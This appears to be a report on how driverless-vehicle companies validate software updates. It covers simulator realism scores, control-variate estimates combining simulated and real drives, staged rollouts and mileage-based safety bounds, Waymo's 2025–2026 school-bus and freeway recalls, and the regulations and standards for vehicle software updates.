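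Comparing only overall statistics is easier but can mislead. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, gives the example of a truck that brakes hard in simulation because it falsely detects pedestrians in crowded scenes, and on the road because it misreads pieces of tyre on a motorway. If each happens ten times in 1,000 drives, the statistics match, but an update that stopped the false detections of pedestrians would eliminate hard braking in simulation and leave it unchanged on the road. A paired test would reveal the mismatch, because the drives in which the truck braked hard in simulation would differ from those in which it did so on the road.

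### Waabi's realism score

Urtasun is the founder and chief executive of Waabi, a Canadian company that develops driverless trucks. In March 2025 she announced that its simulator, Waabi World, had achieved a realism score of 99.7% in paired tests. Waabi copies a moment from a real drive into the simulator, including the road users, weather and road surface. The same software release then drives on from that moment, and Waabi compares the simulated truck's path with the real one:

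realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

The announcement does not define what the distance is relative to. In TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun said the simulator predicts positions to within 10 cm when a truck advances 30 m, which takes one second at motorway speed. The error is about 0.3% of the distance travelled, which fits the score if Waabi calculates it that way.

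Each test lasts about 20 seconds, or 600 m at that speed. If the error stayed at 0.3%, it would reach 1.8 m by the end. The published formula does not distinguish between errors along the road and errors to the side. An error of 1.8 m along the road hardly matters when the next vehicle is 60 m ahead, but the same error to the side could put the truck partly in the next lane.

The average can also be high despite serious disagreements in a few tests. If 990 tests had an error of 0.2% and ten had an error of 10%, the score would still be 99.7%. In those ten tests, the simulated truck could end up 60 m from where the real one did, perhaps because only one of the two trucks braked. These would be the most important tests for safety. Waabi published scores for five examples, between 99.0% and 99.8%, but not the distribution over all its tests.

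It also gave no score for a simpler simulator. Urtasun told TTNews that many of Waabi's trucks drive for hundreds of miles on straight highways. On an empty straight road, a program that assumed constant speed might also score close to 100%. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at Waabi's competitor Wayve, called the match strong but said its significance was unclear without technical details.

The score supports the conclusion that the simulator reproduced the paths of one software release in past drives. Urtasun makes a broader claim, calling the score "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator faithfully reproduces real driving. A paired test needs a real drive, so there are few or no pairs for the rare crashes that make simulation necessary. An updated truck may also brake earlier or leave a different gap, and other drivers may then react in ways that nobody recorded. The simulator may not predict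 those reactions correctly, even if it matched the old version's drives.

### Combining simulated and real drives

An imperfect simulator can still make road tests more informative. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to adjust an average measured on the road, with a statistical technique called control variates.

Suppose a company wants to know how close its cars come to other vehicles on average. It has *n* real drives with measurements *F*, and it has recreated each of them in simulation with measurements *G*. It also has *k* further drives that exist only in simulation, with measurements *G′*. The estimate is

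average of *F* + β × (average of *G′* − average of *G*).

The bracket shows whether the real drives happened to be unusual. If the cars came closer to others in the simulations of those drives than in the other simulations, the road average is probably too low, and the formula raises it. A constant simulator error, such as making every distance 2 m too long, cancels out because it changes both averages in the bracket by the same amount.

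The factor β determines how strongly to correct. The best value is

β = *k*/(*k* + *n*) × Cov(*G*, *F*)/Var(*G*),

where Cov(*G*, *F*) measures how far simulated and real results rise and fall together. If they are unrelated, β is zero and the simulator has no influence. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

[1 − ρ²*k*/(*k* + *n*)] × Var(*F*)/*n*,

where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. Without simulation, the variance is Var(*F*)/*n*.

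For example, suppose 100 real drives have an average closest distance of 9 m. In simulation, the same drives average 11 m, and 900 other drives average 12 m. The squared correlation ρ² is 0.5, and real and simulated measurements both have a standard deviation of 5 m. β is then 0.9 × 0.71, or 0.64, and the estimate becomes 9 + 0.64 × 1 = 9.64 m. The variance falls by 45%, and the standard error falls from 0.50 m to 0.37 m. Road testing alone would need 182 drives to reach this precision.

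More simulation would help only slightly. Even unlimited simulated drives could cut the variance by no more than half, making the estimate from 100 real drives at most as precise as one from 200 real drives alone. To improve it further, the company would need more real drives or a simulator that predicts them better.

### Sim2Val's road data and simulator data

Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, tested the method on real driving with a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes.

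| Road type | Real drives with simulated pairs | Simulated drives only | Variance reduction, distance from lane centre | Variance reduction, closest distance to another vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 138 | 781 | 81.7% | 82.9% |
| Curves | 75 | 423 | 74.3% | 69.5% |

The estimated closest distance at intersections changed from 10.6 m to 9.6 m, and its standard error fell from about 1.0 m to 0.4 m. Road tests alone would have needed 807 drives to be as precise. No larger set of real drives was available to check whether 9.6 m was more accurate.

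The correlation exceeded 0.9 for both measures. Part of this correlation probably comes from the scenes, because a car on a crowded street will be close to other cars in reality and in simulation, however it drives. A high correlation across scenes is therefore weaker evidence that the simulator captures the car's decisions.

A separate experiment used nuPlan and did not test the planner on the road. It improved estimates of closed-loop results by using open-loop results, which are easier to obtain. At intersections this reduced the variance of the estimates by up to 22%, or 35% with a small network that learned to predict closed-loop results from open-loop ones. *X4Val* (2026) includes a similar case study, with open-loop path error as the easier measurement. Open-loop error is a poor basis for approving an update, but it can reduce the number of closed-loop tests needed to judge one.

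Extra simulated runs helped little in Luo and colleagues' third experiment, where simulated results matched real ones poorly. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following a commanded speed was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance by 0.3%. With a learned prediction, the reduction was about 6%.

The statistical guarantee holds only if all the drives, real and simulated, are random samples of the same kind of driving. Companies tend to simulate difficult scenes more often. If the 900 extra drives in the example came from busier streets and averaged 8 m, the formula would lower the estimate to 7.1 m, although nothing on the road had changed.

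Requiring high confidence can also remove the advantage. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* tested several estimators on robot arms, using one simulator setting in place of the real world.

In this 2025 study, the paired results had a correlation of about 0.97, but at higher confidence levels the control-variate interval was no longer narrower than the ordinary one.

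The method also estimates only averages, and a safe average can hide a few terrible drives. It does not help with events that never occurred in the real drives. If none of the 138 real drives contains a crash, *F* is zero every time and has no measurable relation to *G*. The estimated β is then zero, so simulated crashes have no effect on the estimate. The calculated variance is also zero, which would wrongly suggest that the crash rate is exactly zero.

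Luo and colleagues collected all their driving data with one policy, so they did not test whether simulation predicts the effect of an update. Small effects would be hard to detect even with their precision. If a company tested the old and new versions separately at intersections, each with a standard error of 0.42 m, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.60 m, and the company could easily miss that an update brought cars half a metre closer to other vehicles on average. Driving both versions through matching scenes would make the comparison more precise, but the new version would have to control the car on real roads for some of those drives.

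## Approving updates and checking them on the road

Simulation can expose a bad update, but companies can learn how people respond to it only in real traffic. They limit the danger by letting the update control their cars in stages.

### From regression tests to the whole fleet

Engineers usually start with regression tests. They run the new version through a fixed collection of scenarios, many of them past failures, and compare each result with the deployed version's. Individual results can change while the overall pass rate stays level, as happened with PlanTF in ContinualDrive, so engineers have to examine every scenario that the deployed version passed and the new one fails.

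The new version can then run silently in cars that the deployed version is driving. It receives the same live sensor data and plans its own path, and the software records where the two versions disagree. Comma.ai checked its steering-delay estimate this way before using it. Silent running can reveal slow computation, false detections and needless braking on today's roads without endangering anyone. But the test is open-loop, so if the new version would have changed lanes and the deployed version stayed in its lane, the recording doesn't show what would have happened in the other lane.

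Next, a few cars drive with the new version, and the company adds more if nothing goes wrong. It compares these cars with ones still running the old version in the same city on the same days. Waymo's fleet drove 2 million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo's recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles, so each drove about 650 miles a week on average.

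Suppose cars with the old version brake hard once every 1,000 miles. A hundred updated cars that drive 65,000 miles in a week would brake hard about 65 times if the update made no difference. Chance alone would seldom push the count above 81, so a count of 100 would be a clear warning. Serious crashes are much too rare to compare this way, so the company has to assume that more hard braking, more traffic violations or more requests for remote help would precede them.

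If a warning appears, the company can stop the rollout and reinstall the earlier version. This rollback is quick, but it also restores every fault the update had fixed. If both versions are unsafe in the same situation, as in Waymo's flooded-road recall, the company has to keep its cars out of that situation until it has a better version.

### Miles without an event

If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*). For a fleet that has driven *n* miles without an event, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

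e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million miles if one person died.

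A safe system could easily fail this test. Cars with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Even a large fleet driving 2 million miles a week would need more than two and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo had driven more than 200 million driverless miles by 2026. Even if nobody had died in a crash during those miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate.

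An event expected once per million miles needs only about 3 million miles, but a small trial cannot supply even that.

| Cars with the update | Miles per week | Time to drive 3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20,000 | Almost 3 years |
| 300 | 196,000 | 15 weeks |
| 3,067 | 2 million | 11 days |

A staged release can therefore catch an update that makes driving much worse or often causes a new fault. Most of the road evidence about rarer dangers arrives after the whole fleet has the update.

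The formula also assumes that events are independent, but all cars in a fleet run much the same software, and one closed road can cause incidents for several of them. NHTSA's record of Waymo's June 2026 freeway recall gives dates for 13 incidents, all on three days. A million miles with only one closed freeway lane therefore provide very little information about closed lanes. The formula assumes a constant rate too, which is unlikely for a danger such as stopped school buses, because there are few of them in summer.

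### What earlier mileage is worth after an update

The formula assumes that all *n* miles come from the same system. An update breaks this assumption, even if it changes a part that seems unrelated to the danger.

The school-bus failures of 2025 show how an update can make existing features dangerous. Waymo's cars already had features for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA, the August release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that was yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. The old features became dangerous only in combination with the new predictions, so miles driven before August provided no evidence about that combination.

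Engineers can still give the old miles a reduced weight, *w*, between 0 and 1, and replace *n* with

*w* × *n*_old + *n*_new.

Suppose a fleet drove 200 million miles before an update and 10 million after it, and a certain kind of event never occurred. If the earlier miles get a weight of 0.5, the effective distance is 110 million miles and the upper bound is 2.7 events per 100 million miles. If they get a weight of zero, the bound is 30. The weight depends on how similar the engineers judge the two versions to be, not on the mileage.

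Old miles can add little evidence about a new version's safety, even if both versions behave alike in 99% of driving. For that 99%, the old record limits the rate to 1.5 events per 100 million miles of all driving. In the remaining 1%, only new miles count, and the fleet has driven just 100,000 of them, so the bound there is 3/100,000, or 30 events per million miles. Since these situations make up 1% of driving, they could add up to 0.3 events per million miles overall, or 30 per 100 million. The 10 million new miles would give the same bound without any old ones.

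Engineers can still use the comparison to find situations in which the update changed the system's behavior. They can then repeat those situations thousands of times in simulation or on a closed track, whereas a fleet would meet them only occasionally on the road.

The old miles count fully only if the new version is at least as safe in every situation that contributes much to the risk. The mix of roads, weather and traffic must also stay the same, and the company must be as good at noticing events as before. Moving onto freeways or into a snowy city changes that mix, so the old miles would no longer count fully even if the software stayed the same.

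### Waymo's crash record

In December 2025, Waymo said it had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR noted that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. By the autumn of 2026, the company was reporting 95% fewer serious crashes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

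A record this long is good evidence about Waymo's driving as a whole, if it is compared with human driving on similar roads. It is much weaker evidence about the latest release, because it pools many versions. Suppose earlier versions had one injury crash per million miles over 190 million miles, and a new version has three per million over its first 10 million. The new version's rate is three times as high, but the pooled rate rises only from 1.0 to 1.1.

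The change from 91% to 95% does not prove that updates made the cars safer either. Waymo expanded to new cities in the meantime, and serious crashes are few. If human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance, the two percentages would correspond to about four and two crashes by Waymo's cars.

Crash statistics also miss dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone. The release with the school-bus defect reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and the last car received the fix on 17 November. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles in that time. NHTSA lists 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions, so even a complete crash count would not have revealed it.

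### The school-bus fix

US regulators opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). That month, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in how often its cars passed stopped school buses, and found the fault. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix before its next regular update. It validated the new software and installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November.

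If the number of updated cars grew steadily over those 12 days, they drove about 1.7 million miles. Even with no incidents over that distance, the upper bound on the incident rate would have been 1.8 per million miles. About three weeks after the rollout ended, Waymo's chief safety officer nevertheless told KSAT, in *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), that the company believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses.

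By then, there was evidence that a problem remained. A spokesperson for Austin's school district said the district had issued its 20th citation after Waymo reported that the software was fixed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but that the agency keeps the total confidential. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to find out what caused the later incidents.

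The original fix failed if the logs show that the cars again drove on to avoid blocking a priority vehicle. At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software had stopped the car correctly, so correcting its priorities could not have prevented this failure. Waymo would have had to change how its workers verify answers, or stop the car from relying on a single answer.

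Other causes probably existed before the recall too. Atlanta's schools had counted six incidents since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). The recalled software dates from August, and Waymo traced the first known event caused by its defect to 22 September, so any failure in May must have had another cause.

Better reporting may also have raised the later count. Early in its investigation, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably gone unreported, because Waymo's cars drive so many miles. It then asked the company to document them, while school districts had reason to check their buses' cameras. If people search harder after a fix than before it, they can find more incidents even if the cars drive better.

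Most incidents came after the fix, but this does not show whether they became more frequent. In an invented example, 8 incidents happen in the nine weeks before a fix and 12 in the next 24 school weeks. Sixty percent come after the fix, but the weekly rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5. A fair comparison would count failures per thousand encounters with stopped school buses, separate them by cause and use the same detection method for both periods. Waymo could meet the last condition by running its newest detection software on old recordings.

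In November 2026 Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). This is evidence of improvement. The 12 citations in the recall report came within about seven weeks. At that rate, the chance of going two weeks without a citation would be only 3%, and the citation-free period was much longer than two weeks, even excluding the summer holiday. But a citation also requires a camera or police officer to catch the violation, so the inference holds only if enforcement stayed about as strict as before.

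The fix may have corrected the fault Waymo found in October 2025 but left other ways for a car to pass a bus that are just as dangerous to a child crossing the road. An update approval that checked only the original fault would have missed them.

### Freeway closures

Waymo's freeway recall of June 2026 followed a similar course, although more than three months passed between the update and the next known closed-lane failures. The first recall report, filed on 17 June, described the planned remedy only in general terms. In the amended report of 2 July, NHTSA says that, besides changing the driving software, Waymo had improved its handling of planned closures and given remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

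These additions are sensible because advance knowledge of a closure doesn't depend on a network recognising cones. But the nine days of installation before freeway service resumed could provide little road evidence about situations that had occurred on only a few days in spring. When service resumed, the case for the update must therefore have rested mainly on simulation and other testing.

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

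Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, including those with the newer generation of its driving system. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, and it was still developing the final remedy later that month.

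The Burlingame incident closely resembles those behind the June recall, in which cars also entered active construction zones on Bay Area freeways. The DMV stressed that the new incidents occurred after Waymo's earlier corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The June update therefore did not solve the general problem of cars entering construction zones. It may have made such incidents rarer, but it is unknown how many closures the cars passed correctly. It is also unclear whether the software failed to recognise the closures or again gave other hazards too much priority.

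The police traffic break is better described as a new variant. A moving line of patrol cars can close a lane without cones, signs or workers, and a network trained to recognise construction zones may not recognise that the car must stay behind the patrol cars. Better reporting explains less here than it does for the school buses, because Waymo could find most of the incidents in its own logs without relying on bystanders. However, it may have searched those logs more thoroughly after June.

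A separate recall filed the same day concerned people directing traffic by hand. In one collision, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the corrective update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. A US recall can therefore cover a fault already fixed across the fleet, or one that still has no permanent remedy.

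To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Meanwhile, it continues to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. Freeway driving is therefore back at an earlier stage of release, in which a person can prevent a failure from causing an accident.

### How current rules treat changing software

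UN Regulation No. 156 has governed vehicle software updates since 2021. A manufacturer needs a certificate for the system it uses to manage updates, and must be able to identify the software relevant to a vehicle's approval. Before each update, it must assess whether the change affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must obtain an extension of the approval or a new one. The EU has applied these rules to all new vehicles since July 2024. They require an orderly update process but include no test of whether the new version drives better.

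A broader UN regulation on automated driving was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. New UN regulations take effect at least six months after adoption. The draft centres on a safety case, audits of the company's safety management, and monitoring of vehicles in service.

The EU already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which also require a safety management system and in-service reports. The EU's AI Act has little direct effect on these vehicles because Article 2 excludes AI covered by vehicle type-approval law from most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act's provisions on high-risk systems that continue to learn after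 release therefore do not apply directly to a driving policy in an approved car.

In the United States, NHTSA does not approve driving software in advance, so a company can send out an ordinary update without federal permission. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency investigates defects afterwards, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution explains. A company that finds a safety defect must file a recall report, even if the remedy is a software update that owners never notice. If the remedy is not ready, NHTSA requires the company to describe it later in an amended report. States can add their own restrictions. California imposed its freeway ban by changing Waymo's deployment permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

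China controls updates more tightly before release. Since 2021, its industry ministry has barred carmakers from adding or updating automated driving functions remotely without approval. In a joint notice in February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator tightened the registration of remote updates and prohibited companies from using them to conceal defects. GB 44496, a mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates, has applied to newly approved vehicle types since 1 January 2026.

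### Safety cases after a change

Technical standards cover the evidence behind an update in more detail, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 21448 covers hazards in systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a car that detects floodwater and still drives on. After a change, a company following the standard has to reconsider which situations could trigger dangerous behaviour, repeat the relevant tests and watch for unknown hazards in service.

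ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles. It treats training data as part of the safety evidence, alongside the network's design and test results. A company that retrains a network on new recordings has to check whether the old safety argument still holds, even if the code hasn't changed.

Under UL 4600, a company must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its autonomous vehicle is acceptably safe. When the software or its surroundings change, the company must identify the affected claims and update the evidence for them. It must also monitor safety performance indicators, measurements that can show that a claim is false. For the claim "our cars remain stopped for school buses", a suitable indicator is the number of failures per thousand encounters. A single confirmed failure would not necessarily disprove the overall claim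 that the vehicle is acceptably safe, but the company would have to explain the failure and reconsider the evidence.

None of these standards sets a distance that cars must drive before an update counts as proven. A company has to argue that its simulations, track tests and road miles are enough for the change it made. A new voice for the passenger display needs less evidence than a new method of predicting what other drivers will do.

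None of these laws or standards expressly permits a car to retrain its own driving network without supervision. Their approval, testing and recall procedures depend on knowing which software a vehicle runs. If a car changed its own network weights, its release number would no longer identify the software it runs.

Estimating road friction or steering delay fits these procedures more easily. The approved software can include the estimation method and limits on its output, and engineers can test the car across the full range of allowed estimates before release. A company could seek approval for a network's learning procedure in the same way, with fixed limits on what may change, but it would need evidence that every network the procedure could produce within those limits drives safely.
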